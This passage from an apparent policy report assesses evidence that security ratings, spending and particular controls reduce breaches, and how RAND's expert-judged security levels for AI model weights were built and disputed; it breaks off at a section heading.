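In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident, using 258 features calculated for each organisation.

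| Kind of feature | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration faults | 5 | How common each of five faults is, such as untrusted certificates or mail servers that forward anyone's email |
| Malicious activity | 180 | Addresses on blacklists on each of 60 days, counted separately for spam, phishing and scanning |
| Patterns in that activity | 72 | How far, how long and how often activity departs from its average |
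| Size | 1 | Number of IP addresses |

The incidents took place between August 2013 and December 2014 and came from three public collections. Liu and colleagues used about 700 from Verizon's VERIS Community Database, 300 from the blog Hackmageddon and about 150 from the Web Hacking Incidents Database. They left out incidents that involved stolen equipment, deliberate misuse by insiders or an unnamed victim.

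They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees into a risk score between 0 and 1. The training data were roughly the earlier half of the incidents and a similar number of randomly chosen organisations with no reported incident. They tested the classifier on the later half and a much larger random group, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. Splitting by date matters because a random split would have let the classifier learn from later incidents and then be tested on earlier ones.

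On the combined data, the classifier flagged 90% of the organisations that suffered an incident and 10% of those with none on record. With a stricter threshold, it flagged 88% and 4%. On the VERIS data, it performed about as well when the forecast covered up to a year as when it covered a month.

When each kind of data was used alone, the patterns in malicious activity predicted incidents best and the configuration faults predicted them worst. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and processes change slowly, so a network that has been slow to clean up infections will probably stay slow. This gives some support to the idea behind maturity models, that consistent habits matter.

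The classifier may have learned partly to tell large, busy networks from small, quiet ones, which would make the test easier than it sounds. The comparison group came from 2.9 million blocks of addresses in the world's internet registries, while the victims were organisations whose security incidents were recorded in a public database. When a victim rented its web server, the researchers often had to use all the hosting company's addresses, as they did for the city of Mansfield, Ohio. A harder test would compare each victim with similar organisations. Two of the researchers also worked for QuadMetrics, a cyber-risk start-up with an interest in the result.

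No outside team appears to have reproduced these error rates. Three of the original researchers returned to the problem ten years later in *Scoring the Unscorables* (Sarabi, Karir and Liu, 2025). They acknowledge that scan data are missing for many small and medium-sized organisations and that records of who owns which internet address are incomplete. They predicted breaches from the technologies visible on an organisation's website instead, and report high accuracy. They also found that ransomware victims differ from other breach victims, so a model trained on one kind of attack may not work for another. Karir now works for SignetRisk Analytics, so this study has a commercial connection too.

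### Outside measurements and botnet infections

*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) used better maps of which organisation owns which internet address. Researchers at the rating firm Bitsight, where Jacobs then worked, drew up each map by hand, and a second researcher checked it. The data covered almost 37,000 organisations in 2015. However, the outcome measured was infection by botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely, rather than breaches.

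Peer-to-peer file sharing, in which computers swap files directly with strangers' machines, had the strongest correlation with infections per employee, at 0.73. Certificate errors, other encryption faults and risky services such as exposed databases had correlations between 0.14 and 0.18. Together, the measurements explained about 46% of the variation in infection rates, on a logarithmic scale. Edwards and colleagues think poor security management leads to both expired certificates and infections, and do not claim that the certificates cause the infections.

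They also report that organisations with file sharing had 318 times as many infections per employee, other things being equal. But in their formula, that ratio applies to an organisation that shares one file per employee, and 90% of the organisations with any file sharing shared fewer than 0.02 files per employee. At 0.02, the formula gives a ratio of about 12.

Infections are a weak sign of a breach. In a preliminary check of a small set of breaches, Edwards and colleagues found that breached organisations were more likely to have infections. *STRisk* (2024) puts the share at 67.8% of breached organisations, compared with 33% of all organisations in the study. If 2% of organisations suffer a breach in a year, an infected organisation's chance of a breach would be only about 4%. Some of this difference may reflect size, since large organisations have more computers to infect and more data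 to steal.

### Commercial ratings and insurance claims

Insurance claims record losses, including some that never become public. *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared Bitsight ratings at the start of each year from 2018 to 2021 with the incidents that the broker's clients reported during that year. The incident rate was 2.35% across almost 16,000 company-years.

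| Bitsight rating | Risk of an incident relative to the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 |
| 300 to 500 | 4.8 |

Bitsight (2022) described the study as an analysis of 365,000 organisations. Marsh McLennan matched only about 12,000 of them to its insurance clients, and the incident rate implies roughly 370 incidents. InsuranceNewsNet's *BitSight and Marsh McLennan collaborate to bolster organizations cybersecurity performance* reports that the two companies were also business partners.

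SecurityScorecard ran a similar study with Marsh McLennan and found seven factors that correlated with incidents. Incidents were also more common at larger companies, with a rate of 1.6% for those with revenue below $100 million and 9.9% for those above $1 billion. That sixfold difference is larger than the one between Bitsight's best and worst bands, although the two studies defined incidents differently.

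The largest test is *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker that sells insurers tools for using scan data. It combines Bitsight data on 62,000 companies with more than 1,000 insurance claims. Companies in the worst fifth of scan results were 3.17 times as likely to make a claim as those in the best fifth. Adding basic facts such as revenue, industry and country raised the ratio to 6.93. Revenue was the strongest predictor and the number of IP addresses was second, so a good part of the forecast depends on a company's size rather than how well it protects itself.

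Gallagher Re's *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) found that five rating firms often disagreed about the same company. Botnet data, which Edwards and colleagues had used as their outcome, did not improve forecasts of claims. The firms' overall scores also tended to give weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims. Similarly, Marsh McLennan found that four components of Bitsight's rating each correlated with incidents more strongly than the rating itself.

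Both Gallagher Re studies identified the worst fifth of companies well but could hardly distinguish among the other 80%. A company with excellent visible security made about as many claims as one with good security. This is a serious limitation for judging frontier AI developers, which are probably among that 80%.

These studies were not fully independent of the industry, but neither broker gave Bitsight access to its claims data, and both found the same general pattern. An academic study by Sung Choi and Eric Johnson, described in Healthcare IT News' *Hospitals lag other companies in cybersecurity risk ratings*, also found that hospitals with low Bitsight ratings were more likely to suffer a breach. So there is decent evidence that bad ratings go with more breaches, but the relationship is much weaker than Liu and colleagues' error rates suggest.

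### Why most alarms are false

Even if those error rates were right, most alarms would be false, because breaches are uncommon. If 2% of 10,000 organisations suffered a breach in a year, and the classifier flagged 90% of those breached and 10% of the rest, it would raise 180 correct alarms and 980 false ones.

| | Breached | Not breached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
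| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms are correct, or about 16%. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = *bt* / [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

where *b* is the share of organisations that suffer a breach, *t* is the share of those that the classifier flags, and *f* is the false alarm rate. With the stricter threshold of 88% and 4%, the share rises to 31%. For 90% of alarms to be correct while the classifier still caught 90% of victims, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%. Some of the 980 may have had breaches that nobody noticed, in which case the classifier did better than the table suggests.

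An insurer could still use these alarms to set prices, even without knowing which flagged companies would suffer a breach. If each breach cost $500,000, the expected loss would be about $77,600 for a flagged company and $1,130 for any other. If every company paid the same premium, dropping the flagged ones would reduce the loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, by 89%.

The benefit is much smaller in real portfolios. Gallagher Re estimates that dropping the worst fifth of companies would have cut the loss ratio by 16.35%. Insurers presumably already charge risky companies more, which would explain some of the gap. The 2015 error rates also probably don't hold for insured companies.

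Gallagher Re's results give a more realistic idea of what a rating reveals about one company. Suppose that 2% of companies make a claim each year, and that those in the worst-rated fifth are 3.17 times as likely to do so as the rest, which all face the same risk. The yearly risk is then 4.4% in the worst fifth and 1.4% elsewhere. A customer who refused to deal with the worst fifth would turn away about 22 companies that had no claim for every one that did, and 56% of claims would still come from companies the customer accepted.

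An AI developer with hundreds of suppliers is more like the insurer. On the same assumptions, if it had 500 suppliers, the 100 with the worst scan results would account for about 44% of the expected breaches, so it could examine those first.

### When a state has chosen the target

Liu and colleagues state that their method is not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives. Only 16 of the roughly 700 incidents from the VERIS database were espionage, while 368 were attacks on web applications. Missing every espionage case would lower a classifier's detection rate on those incidents by only about two percentage points, so a high rate would not show that it can predict espionage.

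Liu and colleagues interpret their score as the likelihood that an organisation falls victim if someone targets it, and argue that every major organisation should assume it is a target. But that likelihood depends on who the attacker is. Gallagher Re thinks companies with no exposed flaws are probably safe from most untargeted malware. A state can still try to exploit a zero-day, compromise a supplier or bribe an insider.

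The classifier gave Sony Pictures a score of 0.90, above the alarm threshold of 0.85, in the year of an attack that the US government blamed on North Korea. This is only one case, and about 10% of organisations with no reported incident also scored above the threshold.

Suppose a developer faces a 2% yearly risk of a breach by ordinary criminals and a separate 5% risk of one by states, and that scan results are unrelated to the state risk. Its total risk is about 6.9%. In the 10,000-organisation example, only 0.23% of unflagged organisations suffered a breach, so a clean scan would lower the developer's total risk to about 5.2%. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from states.

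The systems that hold the weights may not appear in the scan, because they can sit on a private network or in a rented data centre whose addresses belong to the cloud provider. Edwards and colleagues warn that heavy use of cloud services makes a company's network look smaller and the provider's look larger. Machines that use the newer address system, IPv6, are also hard to find. Gallagher Re reports that a scanner can cover every address in the older system, IPv4, in about 45 minutes, but would need at least 300,000 years to try every IPv6 address. Rating firms therefore have to find IPv6 machines by other means, and may miss some.

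A developer that needed a good rating could renew its certificates, close unused ports and patch its public website without changing anything near the weights. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting the breach records used for training had little effect, but they did not test the effect of organisations fixing only what a scanner can reach.

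## Spending, control adoption and breach rates

Outside scans show only a small part of what a company does to protect itself. Economists and insurers have studied whether companies that spend more on security, or adopt particular controls, suffer fewer breaches.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information. Their model, which *Investing in Cybersecurity* sets out, starts with the probability *v* of a breach under current conditions and the loss *L* that a breach would cause. The expected loss is therefore *vL*. If the company spends a further amount *z*, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), called the breach probability function. The company's net benefit is

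[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

and it should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

The answer depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each additional dollar helps less than the one before, and worked through two classes of function:

*S*₁ = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β* and *S*₂ = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

where *α* and *β* describe how productive the spending is. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of a breach that would cost $10 million, so its expected loss is $1 million. In the first class, with *β* = 1 and *α* = 4 per million dollars, spending $250,000 halves the chance of a breach and saves $500,000 in expected losses. Another $250,000 would save only $167,000, so the company should stop at the first $250,000, or 25% of its expected loss.

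For the second class, let *c* = *α* ln(1/*v*), so the function becomes *v*e^(−*cz*). The best spend is then ln(*k*)/*c*, where *k* = *cvL*, or ln(*k*)/*k* as a share of the expected loss. That share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when *k* = e. The first class has the same upper limit. This limit is the source of a widely quoted rule that a company should never spend more than 37% of its expected loss on security.

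The rule does not hold for every function with diminishing returns. If spending *z* million dollars reduced the probability in the example to *v*(1 − *z*)², the best spend would be $500,000, or 50% of the expected loss. The Colorado State University lecture slides *Quantitative Cyber-Security* point out that Gordon and Loeb derived their model without data, so it does not show which function applies to real companies.

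The model is poorly suited to AI weights. In the second class, if an attacker is certain to succeed (*v* = 1), no amount of spending changes the probability, so the best spend is zero, which is a strange result for a developer facing a state. The loss *L* also includes only the developer's own losses, although stolen weights could harm many other people. Finally, the model treats security as a single budget, but a developer has to choose between particular controls.

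### Why better-protected companies can record more breaches

Researchers have often used hospitals to test whether security spending works, because US law requires hospitals to disclose breaches and an industry database lists the technologies they use. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, studied more than 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They counted each hospital's security technologies, from firewalls and encryption to iris scanners. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach, the opposite of what they had expected.

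When firewalls are associated with more breaches, one likely reason is reverse causation, since companies often buy protection after an attack. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 companies and a protective measure that halves the yearly risk of a breach.

| | With the measure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in January | 200 | 800 |
| Breached during the year | 20 (10%) | 160 (20%) |
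| Companies in December, after 80 of the 160 victims buy the measure | 280 | 720 |
| Of these, breached during the year | 100 (36%) | 80 (11%) |

A researcher who surveyed the companies in December would conclude that the measure more than triples the risk.

Better detection can hide the benefit too, just as it can make a mature security programme look worse than a careless one.

Size has a similar effect because large companies both buy more security and attract more attacks. In Hajizada and colleagues' 2024 dataset of security products at 537,220 companies, 43% of companies with at least 500 employees had products for three or more of the NIST framework's functions, compared with 19% of mid-sized ones. Suppose a security measure halves the yearly risk of a breach, from 40% to 20% for large companies and from 5% to 2.5% for small ones. If 90 of 100 large companies have the measure, but only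 90 of 900 small ones do, the yearly breach rate is 11% among companies with it and 5% among those without it.

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of reverse causation. It matches each of 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 to an organisation of similar size in the same industry with no known attack, then compares how many of 12 categories of security product each group used before and after the attacks.

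| Average number of product categories | 2018 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked organisations | 1.87 | 4.31 | +2.44 |
| Matched organisations | 2.01 | 3.59 | +1.58 |

The attacked organisations added 0.86 more categories than the others, a statistically significant difference. They also shifted towards large, established suppliers. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data* (2022), by Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, examines the same reaction in hiring. Hajizada and colleagues report that breached companies hired more IT and security staff.

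In 2018, before the attacks, the organisations later hit by ransomware had about as many kinds of security product as those that escaped. This doesn't support the idea that buying a wider range of products keeps ransomware out, although a study of only 102 pairs could easily miss a modest protective effect. A list of products also doesn't show whether anyone configured them properly.

However, reverse causation may not explain the hospital result. Angst and colleagues checked whether purchases predicted breaches in later years and whether breaches predicted later purchases, and their findings barely changed. The researchers suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers.

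Hospital size seems a more likely explanation. Their breach equation left out size, which they used only in a later step to predict each hospital's type. They also counted a breach at a parent company as a breach at every hospital it owned, so one incident at a chain of 100 hospitals would count 100 times. This gave them 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study using the same breach databases had found 234. If large chains buy more security technology, this way of counting would make the technology look harmful.

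Angst and colleagues' explanation is that some hospitals adopt security symbolically, to satisfy regulators and the public, while others build it into their daily work. Their model sorted hospitals into two groups, and breaches rose steeply over time in the group they called symbolic. But the model used the breach records to form the groups, so the finding that symbolic adopters had more breaches partly reflects how they were grouped. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group. That fits the explanation, although such hospitals may differ in many other ways. Even in the other group, hospitals with more technologies did not have fewer breaches.

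### Designs that separate cause from effect

*SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, warns that simple statistical relationships can be spurious and proposes a causal model to avoid this problem.

A panel follows the same organisations over time, so researchers can see whether protection came before or after a breach. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an organisation is to suffer a breach next if it has avoided one so far. According to Johnson (2013) in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data*, they followed 2,386 US hospitals over five years and found that investments made before any breach were associated with lower failure rates, and were more cost-effective, than investments made in reaction to one.

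This is better evidence than a single survey, but the two groups of hospitals may differ in other ways. Hospitals that invest in response to a breach have already proved vulnerable, and they may have other weaknesses that the new tools don't address. Those that invest early may simply have better managers.

*Where is IT in Information Security* followed 260 US-listed companies for eight years and found that IT investment and breaches influenced each other. Investing in security measures did not reliably prevent breaches unless the company was also highly aware of threats and how to counter them. The researchers estimated awareness by counting security-related terms in companies' regulatory filings, so the estimates may partly reflect the writing style of the companies' lawyers.

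Another design uses an instrument, something that leads some companies to adopt more protection but has no other connection to their breaches. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, applied this design to a mandatory official survey of Israeli companies from 2020 and 2021. The survey asked which of 20 precautions each company used and whether it had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. The researchers analysed the 993 companies that knew about government security guidance from June 2017. Their instrument was whether a company said it had fully implemented that guidance.

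In an ordinary regression, each extra precaution went with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. Using full implementation of the guidance as an instrument reverses the sign. Companies that had fully implemented the guidance used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% of them had an incident. The rest used 14.7 precautions, and 49% had an incident. Dividing the 7-point difference in incidents by the 1.1 extra precautions suggests that each precaution lowers the chance by about 6.4 points. After adjusting for company size, industry and similar factors, Gandal and colleagues estimate a reduction of 4.7 points.

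They also looked at six basic precautions: strong passwords, regular updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

| Share of companies with an incident | Fully implemented the guidance | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Used all six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
| Used fewer than six | 38% | 41% |

In both columns, companies with all six precautions had more incidents, a familiar puzzle. But among companies with all six, those that had implemented the guidance had far fewer incidents than those that had not. Gandal and colleagues take this as a sign that the implementers had adopted their precautions before the year in question.

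For the riskiest companies, which are large and use cloud services and online sales, they estimate that adopting all six basic precautions cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. This 38-point reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase.

The estimate also relies on the assumption that the guidance affects incidents only through the listed precautions. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation of the guidance as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance reduces incidents only by leading companies to adopt precautions. This is hard to accept, because a vigilant company probably also configures its tools better and answers alarms faster. If so, the estimated benefit of the precautions includes the effects of better configuration and faster response. The estimate could also be too small, since some companies may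 have implemented the guidance because of an attack, which would hide part of the benefit. Gandal and colleagues think their estimate is more likely too small than too large.

The survey also counted as incidents attempted attacks that security staff had to deal with, so a company that blocked and investigated an attack counted the same as one that lost its customer database. Only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm.

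Researchers can allow for differences in targeting by comparing companies that face similar numbers of attempted attacks. Gandal, Riordan and Bublil, in *A New Approach to Quantifying*, assembled data that allow this comparison, covering attempted email attacks and breaches at just under 1,000 small and medium-sized UK companies.

Researchers can also estimate a control's effect when a legal mandate reaches some organisations before others. Suppose half of the US states require hospitals to encrypt patient records in 2027 and the rest follow in 2029. If the yearly breach rate falls from 10% to 9% in the first group between 2026 and 2028, but rises from 10% to 12% in the second, encryption appears to have lowered the rate by 3 percentage points. A hospital's own past breaches did not determine when its state acted, so reverse causation is much less of a concern. But the same law might require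 hospitals to report more breaches, which would make encryption look less effective than it is.

None of these designs corrects for breaches that companies never notice, a gap that matters most for espionage.

### Insurance claims and particular controls

Insurers can compare what customers say about their security with the claims they later make. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched the broker's security questionnaires with its US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the claim rate among companies that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes". A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to report an event. The claims include reported events that caused no insured loss.

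The last column of the table, calculated from Marsh McLennan's figures, gives the fraction of all events that would disappear if every company adopted the control, assuming the control caused the whole difference. If a share *y* of companies already has a control with ratio *r*, this fraction is 1 − 1/[*y* + (1 − *y*)*r*].

| Control | Ratio | Companies that have it | Events avoided if all had it |
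|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all systems ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on individual machines | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| A security monitoring centre with set alert thresholds | 2.19 | 88% | 12% |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
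| Simulated phishing at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% | 8% |

Marsh McLennan highlights hardening because it has by far the highest ratio. But 96% of companies said they already had it, so the ratio depends on the 4% that did not. Given the overall event rate of 9.6%, the ratio implies that about 45% of that group had an event, compared with 8% of the rest. A company that cannot enforce basic settings probably has many other problems. If the ratios reflect cause and effect, most companies could gain more from the controls that few of them have.

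That assumption is doubtful, because Marsh McLennan tested each control on its own, without adjusting for company size or other controls, and used only one year of claims. It warns that the ratios cannot be multiplied together, because companies with one control often have others. Companies also had a reason to answer "yes" on the questionnaires, since they knew insurers wanted to see certain controls. The patching question asked about a company's target, which it may not have met.

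Companies that required MFA for all remote logins did slightly better than others, with a ratio of 1.25. But companies that required it on administrator accounts or on the most sensitive systems had more events than others, with ratios of 0.85 and 0.84. Companies that reported all three requirements did better, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh McLennan concludes that MFA helps only when a company uses it widely.

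The modest ratio of 1.44 is compatible with the Microsoft study, in which MFA cut the risk to an individual account by 99%. Suppose 30% of a company's insurance events begin with a stolen password, and MFA prevents 99% of those but none of the others. The company's total risk then falls by about 30%, which gives a ratio of 1.42.

### What a review of 18 studies found

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that linked security controls to real outcomes. Because the studies measured different things, the paper compares how highly each study ranked a control instead of averaging the effects.

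They gave the top rank to attack surface management, which means reducing the number of systems and services an attacker can reach. Some of the evidence for this concerns size, which no security team can change. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators together explained only another 3%. The ranking also relies on Marsh McLennan's hardening result.

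Fast patching came second and has more consistent support. It was among the best predictors of insurance claims in studies using scan data from different rating firms, and it also appears in the questionnaire results. These studies are not fully independent, because several used Marsh McLennan's claims data, but Gallagher Re reached a similar conclusion with different claims data.

The review also includes figures from Coalition and At-Bay, two companies that sell cyber insurance.

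| Condition | Comparison | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| One unresolved critical flaw | 33% more likely to make a claim | Coalition |
| Software that its maker no longer supports | 3.69 times as likely | Coalition |
| Internet-facing devices made by Fortinet | 3 times as likely | Coalition |
| Running Microsoft's email server in-house | Claim frequency of 0.19%, against 0.14% with Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% with Google's | At-Bay |

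Differences between customers may explain some of these gaps. Companies that choose Google's email service, for instance, may be younger and have fewer old systems. Woods and Seymour give an example of the same problem from another study, in which 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help a company restore its files, so it was probably a sign of a better-run company.

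They conclude that how well a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that laws requiring specific controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk. The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a rule can also specify how to implement a control, as CISA's patching deadlines do, and an inspector can check whether a company has complied.

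The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme sets out a few basic controls that companies must have to win certain government contracts. A 2019 study by Such and colleagues, described by Woods and Seymour, tested these controls on four invented company networks rather than against real breaches. The study drew 200 known software flaws at random, of which 137 could have affected at least one of the networks. The controls fully or partly protected against 135 of those 137 flaws (98.5%).

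This does not mean that certified companies suffer 98.5% fewer breaches. The study assumed that companies install patches promptly, which many don't, and attackers do not pick flaws at random. Woods and Seymour cite an estimate that only about 5% of flaws are ever exploited. A better test would compare insurance claims from companies that got certified because a contract required it with claims from similar companies whose contracts did not require it.

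### The size of the effects, and against whom

Fast patching, removing exposed or outdated systems, and limiting administrator rights are the best-supported controls. Companies that neglect one of them typically make between 1.3 and 4 times as many insurance claims as companies that don't, though some of that gap reflects differences in size and management. Monitoring has weaker support, mostly from questionnaires. MFA greatly reduces account takeovers but has a smaller effect on a company's total risk. Investigators also know how attackers use unpatched and exposed machines to get in, which makes the evidence for patching and removing exposed systems more convincing than the statistics alone.

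These effects mostly concern attacks by criminals. An insurance claim usually requires a loss that the customer has noticed, such as locked files or a fraudulent payment. A spy who copies a file and leaves everything running may never cause a claim, so a control could be associated with very few claims even if it is useless against espionage.

Even if the effects did carry over to states, they might be too small. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of stealing a developer's weights, and a regulator wants that chance below 15%. A control that halves the risk would leave it at 45%. The developer would need three such controls, each halving the remaining risk, to reach about 11%, and no study has shown that the benefits of these controls combine in that way.

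## Expert-judged security levels for model weights

Breach records and insurance claims contain too few state attacks to show which protections would stop one. For its 2024 report on model weights, RAND therefore relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The others were six national security officials, six specialists from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two experts on insider threats. More than half worked, or had worked, for the kind of organisation that would have to pay for the protections. They knew how AI companies operate, but had some reason to favour measures those companies would find acceptable.

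### Attacker classes and the levels that match them

RAND defined five classes of attack by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, skill, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. The classes describe operations rather than organisations. A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few at OC5. Each security level (SL) describes a system that should withstand attacks of the class with the same number.

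| Attacker class | Comparable operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 "can likely thwart" these attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 "can likely thwart most" of these efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 "can likely thwart" these attackers |
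| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 "can likely thwart most" of these operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these operations |

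The classes are far apart in budget. An operation with $100 million has ten times the OC4 budget and a tenth of the OC5 budget, so an SL4 system might or might not stop it. The OC4 budget is also only $100,000 per person for the year, including tools and travel. That is realistic only because states already own many of their tools.

The definitions give figures for the attacker but none for the defence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, objects that "likely" is given no probability. If "likely" means 80% confidence and "most" means 80% of operations, an SL4 system can be expected to stop at least 64% of OC4 operations. If both words mean 95%, the figure is 90%. Only the second reading would satisfy a regulator who required an 85% chance of stopping the attacker. Even at 90%, there would be about a 65% chance that at least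 one of ten independent operations succeeded. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since it requires only a plausible claim of protection, which could be wrong.

### From attack routes to protective measures

RAND next compiled its list of 38 attack routes. It included a route if it found evidence of a successful real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The experts then helped score each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each attacker class, first individually and later in workshops.

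A score estimates the chance that one operation by the most capable attackers in the class would succeed with that route. Success means making real progress towards the weights, even if the attackers need other routes to finish the theft. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, plus any specific defence that the route is meant to defeat.

RAND used the scores to help assign protective measures to levels. A measure goes into the lowest level whose attackers have a score above 1 for the route it blocks. For example, if a route scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5, the measure against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 routes are similar, in that they are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND adjusted the resulting lists over several rounds of consultation, partly to add redundancy in case some measures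 fail.

Each list is a benchmark, meaning an example of a system that should reach the level. The levels are cumulative, so SL4 also includes everything in SL1 to SL3. The table gives a few of the measures.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | Servers only, never laptops | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | Physically separate systems with specialised hardware on every outside connection | A completely isolated network, or tamperproof devices that nobody had yet built to RAND's knowledge |
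| Security staff | Qualified people on call at all hours | At least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is more | About 100 people, at least ten with first-hand experience of capable state attackers | A further team that searches for zero-days |
| Independent security layers | none specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Some requirements are concrete enough to check. For example, production systems should receive security updates within about 21 days at SL2, and critical updates within about seven days at SL3. The median organisation in Verizon's data would miss both deadlines. Other requirements refer to maturity models. Each level from SL1 to SL4 requires a higher stage of CISA's zero trust model, and SL3 includes the measures in CMMC Level 3. Those schemes grade practices, and it is uncertain whether good practice stops the attacker, so the same uncertainty applies to the benchmarks.

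The scores don't resolve that uncertainty, because they describe attacks on a weakly protected company. RAND's method didn't include having the experts rescore the 38 routes for a company with all the SL4 measures in place. The scores therefore help show which attacks a developer should worry about, but not how often the recommended measures would stop them.

A developer that claims "SL4" may therefore mean either that its system would probably stop most OC4 operations or that it has carried out the measures in the SL4 benchmark. The second claim is much easier to check, but it doesn't establish the first. A company could carry out every measure and still have a forgotten copy of the weights, or it could reach the same protection by other means. RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It suggests using them to spot a company whose security consistently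 falls short of what experts expect at a given level.

### What the experts disputed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3. Some wanted it slightly stricter or looser, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, SL4 and SL5 would slow research and cost a great deal for little benefit. If the second is right, nobody could honestly certify a system at SL5.

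The feasibility scores were likewise fairly close for OC1 to OC3 and for ordinary hacking, but varied widely for physical break-ins, human spies and compromised suppliers. Large stocks of zero-days were among the most disputed routes, as were side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a machine's radio emissions or how long a computation takes.

Experts can learn about criminals from thousands of investigated intrusions, and the insurance data support some of the same basic measures, such as fast patching, so the experts' agreement on the lower levels deserves some trust. They have much less evidence about state attacks. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the people with the best information often cannot share it with the others.

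A single score can hide this kind of disagreement. Suppose nine experts give a route a score of 1 for OC4, and a tenth, who has seen a state use it, gives it a 5. The average is 1.4, which rounds to 1, so the measure that blocks the route would not appear at SL4. RAND's scores were not strict averages, and RAND set aside the opinion of anyone who called an attack infeasible when evidence showed that such attackers had carried it out. But it can do this only when such evidence is available. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, so some scores may reflect few opinions.

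Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's SL3 benchmark is a compromise that sets a different limit for each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights if the system restricts what comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The experts also disagreed about egress limits.

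The experts agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones matter most. RAND included decoy files at SL3, for instance, although many experts believe such traps don't work. This disagreement makes it hard to grade a real company, which will usually have most of the measures but not all. If a developer lacks three of the SL4 measures, the benchmark doesn't show whether the gap is trivial or critical.

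The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of a chip. But the technology was not ready. RAND noted in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

### Two, four and eight layers

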